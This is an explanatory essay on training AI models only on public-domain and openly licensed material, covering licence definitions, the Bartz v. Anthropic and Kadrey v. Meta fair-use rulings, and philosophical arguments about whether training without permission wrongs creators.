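# Public-Domain and Openly Licensed Training Data and the Ethics of Training AI on Web Content

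## What AI models are trained on, and what public domain and open licence mean

Open-only training means training an AI model solely on works in the public domain and works that their owners have licensed for any reuse. Most developers instead copy text, images and sound from the web in bulk, usually without asking the people who made them. Many of those people object, and open-only training is one proposed response. Judging it requires some idea of how much material a model needs, and fairly exact definitions of "public domain" and "open licence", terms that people often use loosely.

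### Pretraining and web crawling

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a stage called pretraining. Software first splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more likely next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and also facts, because predicting the next word well often requires knowing something about the subject. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns the structure of language and builds up broad knowledge of the world. In the next stage, post-training, developers use human ratings and worked examples to make the model more useful and safer, as Anthropic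 explains in a notice about its models.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model, so rough figures exist for recent systems. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same figure for text for Claude Opus 5, as does *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a comparison of these filings, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. "More than 10 trillion" is the highest of the three bands on the EU form, so the real totals could be several times larger. At about three quarters of an English word per token, 10 trillion tokens would fill about 75 million novels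 of ordinary length.

Developers find text in such quantities mainly on the web. They collect it with a crawler, a program that downloads a page, saves it, and follows its links to other pages, where it does the same. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit organisation maintains. Besides web text, OpenAI uses material from partner companies, conversations with users whose settings allow it, and synthetic text from its earlier models. Anthropic adds commercially licensed datasets and printed texts that it has acquired.

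Most of what a crawler collects is under copyright. Anyone who writes down or records something original gets copyright in it automatically, without registering it or printing a notice. Protection commonly lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The web is about 35 years old, so copyright has expired on almost nothing written for it.

Training on this material means copying it several times. The crawler saves a copy, the developer stores another in a dataset, and the training program reads from that dataset. Copyright is primarily a right to control copying. According to *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), a brief by Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the best-known standard licences, courts and policymakers largely accept that training involves reproducing works. They disagree about when the law allows it. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or general patterns,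 which are what developers build models to learn. This is one reason the question has led to more than 50 lawsuits in the United States alone.

### The public domain

A work is in the public domain when nobody holds copyright in it. Anyone may then copy, change or sell it without asking or paying.

Most older works enter the public domain when their copyright expires. In the United States, copyright in a book from the early twentieth century lasts for 95 years from publication, so another year's worth of books enters the public domain every January. Kandpal and colleagues, who gathered their texts in late 2024, used books published before 1929 as the cutoff. In 2026 the cutoff is 1931. Some later books are also in the public domain, because American law once required owners to renew their copyright and many never did. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman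 and colleagues, 2025) cites a New York Public Library estimate of about 480,000 such books from 1929 onwards, though nobody had yet identified the titles.

Other works never had copyright. American copyright law excludes whatever federal employees write as part of their jobs, so a vast body of reports, regulations and official notices is in the public domain from the day of publication. Not every country has this exclusion. The official record of debates in the British Parliament, for instance, is free to reuse only because Parliament publishes it under an open licence.

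An owner can also give up copyright, usually with CC0, a Creative Commons legal text that waives all rights in a work. Owners can do this with everyday material too. For example, the makers of Ubuntu, a free operating system, have released the logs of their public chat channels since 2004 into the public domain.

Each country sets its own copyright terms, so a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. Agatha Christie's novel *The Secret of Chimneys* was published in 1925 and has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021. In Britain, where the term depends on when the author died, it stays under copyright until the end of 2046 because Christie died in 1976. Anyone building a dataset for worldwide use has to decide which country's rules to apply, which Baack and colleagues count among the main difficulties.

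### Open licences

With an open licence, the owner keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance to use, change and share the work for any purpose. The usual test of whether a licence qualifies is Open Knowledge's *Open Definition*, which is based on older rules for free software. It requires the permission to be irrevocable, free of charge, and open to all people and all purposes, including sale. People must also be free to alter the work and share the altered version. The owner may attach only a few conditions, of which the most important are attribution, which requires users to credit the author, and share-alike, which requires them to distribute copies and adaptations under the same licence or a similar one. Kandpal and colleagues used this test to choose texts for the Common Pile, their eight-terabyte collection of open material.

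Creative Commons licences are the most common for writing, pictures and video, and Creative Commons' *Sharing Openly, Sharing Globally* puts the number of works under them in the tens of billions. CC BY essentially requires only credit. CC BY-SA, the licence on Wikipedia's text, also requires share-alike. Programmers more often use the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and sell the code as long as the copyright and permission notices stay with it. The full text, reproduced in *MIT License* in SPDX's register of software licences, is three short paragraphs long.

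Four of the six Creative Commons licences are not open. An open licence must allow people to use a work for any purpose and to change it. Licences marked NC ("noncommercial") forbid uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment, and those marked ND ("no derivatives") forbid sharing modified versions. Open Knowledge's *Non-Conformant Licenses* lists these licences as non-conformant for these reasons, and Creative Commons (2013) agrees that none of its NC or ND licences meets the definition of an open licence. A Creative Commons logo on a page therefore does not show that the work is open. The NC restriction matters particularly for AI because the largest models are commercial products.

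### Freely accessible and free to reuse

A work is freely accessible when anyone can read it without paying, but this does not mean that anyone may copy it. Much of the confusion over AI training comes from phrases used for both free access and permission to copy. Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot collects pages that are "freely available to anyone browsing the internet", meaning that anyone can open them. Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (2024) also uses "freely available" to explain the public domain. OpenAI describes its web material as "publicly available data", a phrase that also covers pirated books once somebody has posted them. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies models by the source of their data, told Axios that the phrase does not imply anyone's permission and amounts to saying that the company did not break into a system.

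The European Commission makes the same distinction in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), where it warns developers that a dataset anyone can download for free may still contain protected works.

A dataset can carry an open licence while the documents inside it do not. Compilers may own rights in how they selected and arranged the material, and they can license those rights, but they cannot license other people's articles. Baack and colleagues give the example of Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. Many people think Dolma is openly licensed because of the licence on the collection, but the web pages in it still belong to whoever wrote them.

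A work can also be free to reuse but hard to obtain. Many public-domain books exist only on paper. Google, in partnership with libraries, scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, but it does not offer unrestricted bulk access even to those it considers public domain.

Five ordinary examples show how the categories fall out.

| Work | Free to read? | Who may reuse it | Status | Fit for open-only training? |
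|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel published in 1925 | Yes, if someone has scanned it | Anyone in the United States; elsewhere it may depend on when the author died | Public domain (US) | Yes |
| A Wikipedia article | Yes | Anyone who gives credit and keeps the licence on adapted versions | Open licence (CC BY-SA) | Yes |
| A personal blog with no licence notice | Yes | Only the author, and people with the author's permission | Copyright, all rights reserved | No |
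| A photograph under CC BY-NC | Yes | Anyone who gives credit, for noncommercial purposes | Licensed, but not openly | No |
| A newspaper article bought under contract | Often not | The buyer, within the terms of the contract | Paid licence | No |

People tend to misjudge the blog, which is under full copyright by default, even though its author may never have thought about copyright and may not mind copying. The newspaper article isn't open either, even though the developer paid for permission to use it, because the permission covers no one else. Open-only training therefore excludes some works whose owners have agreed to their use. Fairly Trained applies a looser standard and accepts models trained on either licensed or public-domain data.

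### Copying without a licence

Developers who train on the other works in the table without permission need a legal rule that excuses the copying. In the United States, fair use permits some uses of protected works without permission. Courts apply it case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Judges have so far ruled both ways on AI training, according to Hollich's slides for Creative Commons, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*.

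The text-and-data-mining exception in EU law allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, and Creative Commons considers AI training to involve such analysis. Research organisations may use the exception for scientific work even if the owner objects. Everyone else must leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights in a machine-readable form.

That last condition is an example of opt-out, a rule under which a developer may use a work until the rights holder objects. On the web, the most common way to object is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access. OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers respect it. Under opt-in, a developer may use a work only once the rights holder has agreed. If a blog's owner does nothing, a developer may use the blog under opt-out but not under opt-in.

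### The proposal

Open-only training would apply the stricter default without waiting for a court or legislature to impose it. Developers would train only on works that nobody owns and works whose owners have already given everyone permission, even if other works are easy to download. They would not need to argue about fair use or search for opt-outs.

The case for training only on public-domain and openly licensed material rests on five claims. Training on people's work without their permission wrongs them. An open licence is a form of permission that removes the wrong. The supply of open material is large and varied enough to build useful models. Outsiders can check whether a developer has used only open material. Some complaints would remain, such as a writer's complaint that a model competes for the same readers, but they are not serious enough to make the change pointless.

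## Access, use and compensation as separate questions

When a developer trains a model on a novel without permission, the author might object to how it obtained a copy, to the training itself, or to how it handled payment. People who argue about AI and copyright often conflate these issues, treating evidence of piracy as an argument against training, or the fact that anyone can read a page as an argument for it.

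### Three questions

The access question is whether a person may obtain a copy of a work. The answer depends largely on whoever controls the copy. A bookshop can charge for it, a library can ask for a membership card, and the operator of a website can require a login or block crawlers.

The use question is whether a person who has a copy may do a particular thing with it. The answer depends on the purpose. Someone who buys a novel may read it, lend it and quote a few lines in a review, but may not print and sell her own edition. Whether she may train a model on it is another use question.

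The compensation question is whether anyone owes anyone money, and for what. People pay for copies, as when they buy a book, and for uses, as when a studio buys film rights. The recipient need not be the creator.

Each of the three questions has a legal and a moral version. The legal versions are harder to keep apart, because obtaining a work on a computer usually means copying it, which copyright restricts. A judge who asks whether someone could lawfully download a book is therefore already applying the rules about use.

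Creators tend to divide these questions slightly differently. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites interviews with visual artists, writers and programmers, and lists their needs as consent, compensation and credit. Consent mostly concerns use, and credit is a condition on use, like the attribution that CC BY requires. The list does not include access, although Anthropic lost in court on that issue.

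### Cases in which the answers differ

Suppose a critic downloads a pirated scan of a recent novel and quotes three sentences from it in a review. Quoting them is fine, as it would be if she had bought the book, but downloading the scan is not, since the novel was on sale. She arguably owes the price of a copy.

Suppose an AI company buys the same novel in a shop, scans it and trains a model on the scan. Nobody can complain about how the company got the book, but authors and AI companies dispute whether it may train on the book. The company has paid the shop, and the novelist gets a royalty if the copy was new.

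A public-domain book behind a paywall is free to use but costs money to access. Some companies scan eighteenth-century pamphlets and sell libraries subscriptions to the scans. Nobody owns the texts, since their authors died more than 200 years ago, but a person without a subscription can't open the files. The fee pays for scanning and hosting. A subscriber's contract may forbid bulk downloading, but it doesn't bind anyone else. Someone who finds the same pamphlet in an archive may photograph it and train a model on it without asking permission.

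Websites can separate the two questions in a similar way. The operator of an encyclopedia licensed under CC BY-SA might use robots.txt to block AI crawlers because their traffic slows the server. The operator has then refused one way of collecting articles that their writers have given everyone permission to reuse. A developer could respect the block and still get the same text from a copy posted elsewhere.

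It is probably more common for the operator to admit crawlers and the author to object. The designer Louie Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, complained that he can block crawlers on his own server but that other people repost his work on sites where he does not control robots.txt. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most Reddit pages, after catching AI companies taking posts from the Archive's copies. The news dismayed the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Reddit made this decision about posts its users had written, and people who consult the Archive for other reasons also lost access. A block in robots.txt shows what a site's operator thinks about access but is weak evidence of what its authors think about use.

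Payment can also be required where permission is not. In the United States, once a songwriter has allowed the release of a recorded song, any musician may record a new version without asking, but must pay the songwriter a royalty at a rate set by a panel of federal judges. A legislature could treat AI training the same way, allowing all of it for a fee, so that creators would be paid but could not refuse. Permission can also be required without payment, as when a photographer lets any charity print her pictures for free but expects it to ask first.

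### Bartz v. Anthropic

An American court had to separate these questions in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the first major ruling on whether fair use covers training generative AI. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair-use question in his *Order on Fair Use* on June 23, 2025.

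According to the order, one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate library LibGen that June, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. Staff later became less willing to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the copies. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all these files into one internal library, which it meant to keep forever, and its engineers chose sets of books from it to train particular models.

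Anthropic argued that all of this copying served one purpose, training, and that Alsup should judge it as a whole. He disagreed and drew on a 1992 case about the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had copies of scientific articles in the company library, in personal collections and, occasionally, in the laboratory. Texaco had paid for the library copies. The personal copies infringed copyright, but copies for the laboratory might have been fair. Alsup likewise sorted Anthropic's copies into groups and applied the four fair-use factors to each.

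| Factor | Copies for training | Bought books, scanned for the library | Pirated books kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

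Alsup considered training highly "transformative", the term American judges use when a copier puts a work to a new purpose instead of offering a substitute for it. He compared the models to people who read widely and then write. He reasoned that such people may have to pay to get a book, but not each time they remember it or draw on it. The authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that such copies would have made this a different case.

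The authors also pointed out that Anthropic could have managed without their books. Alsup agreed that the company could have, for instance, hired writers to produce examples of good prose and spent more on computing. But he thought a model needs so much text that using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to the income from it. On his view, Anthropic could train on the books and owed their authors nothing for doing so.

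He approved the scanning on narrower grounds. One digital file had replaced one paper book, and nobody outside the company had received a copy.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. He treated building a permanent library as a separate use, in which pirated files replaced books that Anthropic could have bought. Training on some of the files afterwards did not excuse the library, and buying the same titles later did not remove liability, though it might reduce the damages. When he analysed the training copies, however, he did not distinguish between those made from pirated files and those made from bought books, so a company could apparently train lawfully on a book it had no right to possess.

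The parties settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). According to a Washington Post report that Willison cites, Anthropic said the files covered by the settlement were not used in its commercially released models. If so, the company paid for having the books rather than for training on them.

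Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected its treatment of access in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed that downloading and training were different uses, but he wrote that a court must judge the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which here was training (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025). As an example, he said it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library in order to write an article about pirate libraries.

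Chhabria was stricter than Alsup about training itself. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", and that companies would generally need to pay. Meta won because the authors had not presented adequate evidence of harm to their market. Unlike Alsup, who condemned the access but excused the use, Chhabria made the legality of the access depend on the use, which he doubted would usually be lawful.

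*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarizes the American cases as treating use, acquisition and market effect separately and requiring that acquisition be lawful. This summary fits Alsup's ruling better than Chhabria's. Neither decision set a nationwide rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

The same disagreement is now before a court in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein will soon consider whether OpenAI's training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that taking texts from unsavoury sources is not a separate use and bears only on the market factor. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues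 that a company's knowing use of pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use.

### Whether the legal line is also a moral one

Alsup drew a line between taking a book from a pirate site and buying a copy, which reflects the familiar moral rule that people should not take for free what is on sale. He defended it by asking what would happen if everyone with a research purpose could take books from pirate sites. Anthropic had conceded at the hearing that this would destroy academic publishing. The rule seems right for access, with exceptions for works that nobody sells. Alsup himself distinguished an earlier case in which critics of a cult quoted from a training manual that only its trainees could get.

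It is less convincing as a rule about use. Suppose two novelists both object to AI training. One learns that a company pirated her book, and the other that a company bought his second-hand for four dollars, scanned it and trained on it. He has no complaint about access, but the company still did what he objected to. He also earned nothing from the purchase, since, as Willison points out, authors get no money from the sale of used copies. Somebody did pay for that copy when it was new, and people may pay more for new books because they can resell them. Publishers therefore have a reason to care whether companies buy or pirate books, but this doesn't resolve the objection of an author who never wanted his work in the training data.

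Alsup also did not rest his decision on Anthropic's bad faith, which most people would count in a moral judgement. Anthropic knew that the libraries were pirated, and the order quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog". For the purposes of the motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith. Alsup set this aside because the Supreme Court had told judges to look at what a copier does with a work, not at the copier's intentions. Bad faith would have mattered only later, in setting damages.

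The line gives almost no guidance about text from the web. A typical blog is free to read, so a company that crawls it has not avoided paying for it. Alsup noted that Anthropic might also have copied blog posts, but neither side had raised the matter and he did not address it. *Judge Alsup's Solomonic judgment on fair use in AI training* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) observes that his ruling also left open what "pirated" means. The word plainly covers LibGen, but it is harder to apply to a website that reposts somebody's essay without asking, as happens to Mantia's work. A rule that requires companies to buy their copies therefore offers little to people who write for the web, who usually object to the use of their work.

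### The argument for open-only training

Once these questions are apart, the five claims behind open-only training can take a more exact form:

1. Training a model on a work without permission wrongs the work's creator.
2. For public-domain and openly licensed works, no permission is missing.
3. Developers can build useful models from these works alone.
4. Developers can keep to this restriction, and outsiders can check that they do.
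5. Open-only training leaves no comparable wrong to creators in place.

The conclusion is that developers should train only on public-domain and openly licensed works.

Premise 1 is about use, so buying a copy does not satisfy it. Anyone who accepts it must think Anthropic wronged the authors whose books it bought and scanned, even though Alsup found this lawful. Readers persuaded by his comparison with human readers will reject the premise. Without it, the other four premises give no moral reason for the restriction, though a developer might still adopt it to avoid lawsuits.

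Premise 1 also mentions the creator, but legal permission comes from the rights holder. If a scientist has signed over her copyright to a journal, the journal may sell training rights to her article against her wishes. On a strict reading of the premise, the developer has then wronged her, even though it holds a valid contract.

Premise 2 covers two different situations. Somebody has given permission to use an openly licensed work, whereas the claim about a public-domain book is that nobody has given permission because developers no longer need anyone's.

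The Bartz order contains some evidence on the practical premises. Alsup wrote that fair use is at its weakest when a copier could have achieved the same thing without the work. If premise 3 is true, AI companies will find it harder to argue that they need everyone's books, although Anthropic still won on training. The evidence on premise 4 is discouraging, because even with a court's help the plaintiffs could not get a full account of which books Anthropic had used for which models. Anthropic gave them a spreadsheet of what various training sets contained and later took it back. However, Anthropic had no commitment to open material, and a company that had promised to publish its sources would be easier to check.

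The word "comparable" in premise 5 allows for some remaining complaints, as long as none is as serious as the wrong in premise 1. Besides the five premises, the argument needs the ordinary assumption that developers should avoid wronging people when they reasonably can.

The argument also does not rule out paid licensing. A developer that buys a licence from a novelist who owns her copyright has her permission, so premise 1 gives no reason to object. The premises support training with permission, and training only on open data is one demanding way to do that. Someone who wants to exclude paid licensing needs another reason, perhaps that outsiders can inspect open data but cannot usually inspect private contracts.

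The proposal mainly concerns use, so a developer could follow it while downloading thousands of public-domain pamphlets with a borrowed university password, or while crawling an openly licensed encyclopedia whose operator had asked it not to. The legal status of the texts does not remove whatever is wrong with that conduct.

The proposal does not address compensation. A developer that trains only on open material owes nothing for the right to use it, and the novelists whose books it leaves out receive nothing. Publishers that now sell content to AI companies, as Willison notes Dotdash Meredith does to OpenAI, would lose that income if every developer adopted the rule. Open-only training would suit writers who want AI companies to leave their books alone, but it would not help writers who want a share of the companies' revenue.

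## Whether training on a work without permission wrongs its creator

Premise 1 holds that a developer who trains a model on a work without permission wrongs the person who made it. Wronging people is different from making them worse off. A café that opens beside another may take half its customers without wronging its owner, while someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her even if nothing comes of it. A court's ruling doesn't settle whether the creator was wronged, since the law permits a lot of bad conduct. A defender of the premise has to say what developers do to creators that they have no right to do.

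Many artists say that developers who train AI on their work without permission are stealing from them. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze looked for a sound version of this charge.

### Theft of labour

Goetze starts from the protests that followed a fine-art competition at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022, where first prize went to a picture made largely with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. The protesters used the word "theft" in several senses, most of which do not fit what developers do.

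A 2023 open letter from the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting called the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history". This is literally false, because a heist deprives the owner of the painting, while scraping copies a digital file and leaves the artist's own file in place. Goetze reads the phrase as emphasis and thinks critics who refute it as a literal claim are arguing in bad faith.

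Plagiarism means claiming credit for something that another person made. Image generators sometimes help users do this by accident. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain prompts make a model return a blurry near-duplicate of a picture in its training data, though such cases are uncommon. A student who submits a generated image in a painting class also plagiarises, but only because she deceives her teacher. If the assignment were to write a good prompt, she would have done nothing wrong.

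Imitation of style is closer to what the artists have in mind. Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, users found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts. The company disabled this only after he objected in public, and he and other artists report less interest in their commissioned work. Still, beginners have always copied the artists they admire, and nobody can say exactly where that becomes ripping someone off. Many users also generate pictures without imitating any particular artist. Goetze concludes that style theft is a common abuse of the technology, but that not every use of it is theft.

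That leaves theft of labour. One digital artist, in a tweet since deleted, compared training data to wheat. Bakers may compete over bread, she or he argued, but they have to buy their wheat, whereas AI companies send robots to harvest it from other people's fields. Goetze builds this into an argument with the help of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
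2. When people work on materials that they are entitled to use, they mix their labour with those materials and come to own the result.
3. Artists work on materials that are open to everyone, such as language, stories, techniques and public-domain works. They therefore own the pictures they make.
4. A developer that builds a model from those pictures without permission is like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain. The thief worked too, but has no right to the cake, because the grain belonged to someone else.

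Philosophers have long questioned step 2. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Goetze sets aside doubts about what mixing labour means. Goetze's argument concerns what the law ought to respect and makes no claim about existing law, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

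Step 4 is harder to accept. A farmer whose grain is taken has less to sell, but an illustrator still has every drawing after a crawler copies them. The analogy therefore needs another reason why copying them was wrong. The obvious one is that nobody asked permission, but artists use one another's work without asking all the time.

### The comparison with human learning

Artists study, imitate and borrow from works that other people still own. If using the products of someone's labour without asking is theft, much human art is theft. If it isn't, AI art doesn't seem to be theft either. Goetze rejects both conclusions and accepts that the argument must show why AI art is theft without implying that much human art is too.

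People who defend unlicensed training usually take the second option. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, the blogger giovanh (2025) argues that copyright reserves only a short list of acts to the owner, mainly copying, and that learning is not one of them. Anyone who may lawfully look at a picture may therefore learn from it, and an artist who wants to prevent this has to keep the picture private. On this view, a law that let owners license learning separately from viewing would make art depend on records of permissions that only large companies could manage. giovanh excludes companies that train on pirated books, as Meta did, because they had no right to see the books. giovanh also agrees that artists have a real grievance when companies use their published work to compete with them, but thinks a new property right would do more damage than it prevented.

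Judge Alsup, who compared models with human readers, also likened the competition authors face from AI to the competition that would result from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Chhabria, in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" using books to build a commercial product in its effect on the market.

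giovanh is convincing about people. Nobody can read a novel and choose to learn nothing from it, and a rule against learning would be a rule against thinking. Neither point applies to a company that decides which files to put in a dataset. It could leave a novel out at any time, and no one's mind would be any less free. So one can accept that human learning needs no permission and still doubt that the same goes for training.

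It is harder to say which difference matters. *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, also starts from Locke and concludes that the people whose work went into a model partly own what it produces. To avoid giving teachers a share in their students' essays, the article argues that a model's input wholly determines its output, whereas people are spontaneous. Goetze rejects this kind of reply. It makes the artists' case depend on whether human choices are free of prior causes, a question philosophers have not settled. It also fits the technology poorly, since image generators of this type begin each picture from random noise.

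Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* contrasts training with the way people learn to make art, which is by making it with their hands and hardly ever by just looking. This fairly corrects the loose claim that machines learn "just like humans". But training also consists of repeated attempts and corrections, and even a complete difference in method would not explain why the illustrator has a complaint. The words themselves cause some of the trouble, since both "learning" and "theft" tend to imply a judgment about whether training is wrong. The legal historian Michiel Smit, in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, traces the disputes over AI and copyright to a handful of metaphors.

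In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, the philosopher Jonas Bozenhard (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding a right that lets creators restrict AI training without also restricting human learning.

### Norms of sharing

Goetze argues that learning from other people's art differs from training an image generator on it because of what people expect when they share their work. Illustrators who post drawings online know that other illustrators will study them and pick up ideas, and most regard this as a good thing. They don't need to ask each other's permission because they have in effect already agreed. No such understanding covered a company that collected billions of pictures to build an image generator, and most artists did not know it was happening. People have to ask permission when no convention already gives it.

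Similarly, people who tell Facebook where they went to school so they can find old classmates may still object when the company uses that information to target advertisements at them. Goetze also draws on Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who argue that taking information from others is normally impermissible without their consent. Secretly copying someone's notes, for example, is wrong even if the copier does something useful with them.

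In this version of the theft argument, the drawings are the artist's to share because of the labour that went into them, and other artists don't need to ask because the norm already lets them use the drawings. An orchard owner who lets the neighbours pick apples has not agreed to let a juice company in with a harvester, and the company can't defend itself by saying that the neighbours pick apples too. The wrong lies in disregarding the owner's say over who uses the work, so it doesn't matter that the artist still has the file. Goetze adds that when companies disregard artists' wishes on this scale, they also damage the artists' self-respect, which depends partly on how others treat them.

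Some evidence suggests that artists do see it this way. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with queer artists who described the building of image generators as "stealing" and "theft". One compared it to tracing, the direct copying of another fan artist's drawing without consent or credit, which fan-art communities condemn. Another did not trust developers to honour an opt-out. Tracing reproduces a particular drawing, which models rarely do, and interviews with a small group of committed critics can't show what creators in general think. Novels provide broader evidence. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds statements forbidding AI training on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels, across many genres and from both publishers and self-published writers. These statements probably have no legal force, but they do show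 that the books' authors or publishers have not agreed to training.

But the lack of a norm that permits something is weak evidence that people object to it. Search engines have copied most of the web since the 1990s without asking, and few site owners called this theft. *Fair Learning*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, cites the law professor James Grimmelmann's 2016 observation that copyright "has concluded that reading by robots doesn't count". Image generators grew out of models that wrote descriptions of pictures, which can help blind people use the web. Many artists who object to Midjourney would presumably not object to that use. If so, they care about the purpose of the copying, and the fact that no one had agreed to it is not enough to show that it wronged them. Goetze, by contrast, suggests that even some models that generate nothing may involve theft.

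The Prindle Institute article argues that creators who posted work online couldn't have tacitly agreed to its use in AI training, because they had never heard of the technology. This is a good argument for a drawing posted in 2015, but not for one posted in 2026, when anyone with a website can expect AI crawlers to visit it. Still, people can expect something without consenting to it, as when they walk down a street they know has pickpockets. Developers can't obtain permission by ignoring objections until everyone is used to the practice. The notices in novels are relevant because they date from after AI training became public knowledge.

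What people accept also varies from one community to another. Some programmers are glad when a model learns from their code, and some bloggers don't care. An argument from norms therefore doesn't support Premise 1, which covers all creators. It does support the claim that a developer who scrapes the web without asking wrongs a great many people and has no practical way of telling which ones. The case for open-only training can rest on this weaker premise, because a developer who can't tell which creators are willing has a reason to prefer works whose status is already known.

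This account favours training on open material, but it has trouble explaining the public domain. Goetze lists public-domain works among the resources that anyone may build on, and says in a note that an older type of image generator avoids the fault if its developers use a smaller dataset of public-domain or permitted works. An open licence replaces the unspoken understanding among artists with an explicit one, though whether its terms cover AI training is a separate question. If artists own their work because they laboured on it, it is not obvious why their claim should lapse on a date that a legislature chose. Some American novels of the 1950s are in the public domain only because nobody filed a renewal form, and a missed deadline seems a poor reason for a moral right to disappear. In a memorandum of 1694, Locke himself suggested limiting rights in books to 50 or 70 years after the author's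 death or the first printing. But that limit doesn't follow from his theory of labour, so anyone who relies on the theory needs another reason for it, perhaps that later artists also need material to work with.

Goetze also objects that image generators move opportunities from artists to large technology companies, and that this injustice would persist even if artists received royalties. This objection doesn't support premise 1, because a generator trained entirely on old paintings could have the same effect.

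### Copyright and the missing permission

In *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024), one of Bozenhard's starting points, Shoemaker denies that the missing permission is the problem. Shoemaker argues against changing copyright law to make training on a picture without permission an infringement. The paper's example is an imaginary illustrator, David Davidson, who lives on commissions and discovers that his fans are generating pictures in his style. Davidson could complain that he is losing customers, that the AI company is profiting from his effort without paying, or that he no longer controls what appears in the style he invented.

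Shoemaker replies that Davidson's loss of customers is like a weaver's after the power loom arrived. In Shoemaker's view, Davidson may deserve help, but copyright was never meant to protect people from better machines, and an artist has no greater claim to protection than a weaver.

The complaint about profiting from his effort raises the question of how broad an artist's rights should be. In Britain and the United States, the usual justification for copyright is that it encourages people to create. Copyright is automatic and mainly prevents copying, whereas a patent gives an inventor control over every use of an invention, but only if the inventor shows that it is new, useful and not obvious. If Davidson could forbid all uses of his drawings, he would have something like a patent on each of them without meeting those requirements. Other artists would then need licences for the work that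 influenced them. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay large media companies far more than they received. A right that applied only to AI would avoid this result, but Shoemaker considers it arbitrary, because human artists also use earlier art without paying for it.

Shoemaker responds to the complaint about control with a different tradition, associated with France and Immanuel Kant, in which a work is its author's speech. On this view, someone who publishes a book without permission makes the author speak against his will. Training can't do this because it doesn't show Davidson's pictures to anybody. The generated pictures may share his style, but a person who paints in his style doesn't make him speak either.

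Shoemaker also argues that image generators neither contain nor consult copies of the pictures they were trained on. In Shoemaker's comparison, a visitor to the Louvre fills a notebook with the heights, materials and typical curves of the sculptures and sells it to a sculptor. The notebook is not a copy of any statue. The comparison mostly fits finished models, apart from the near-duplicates that Carlini's team found. It fits the developer less well, because the developer saved all the pictures and kept them at least until training was over.

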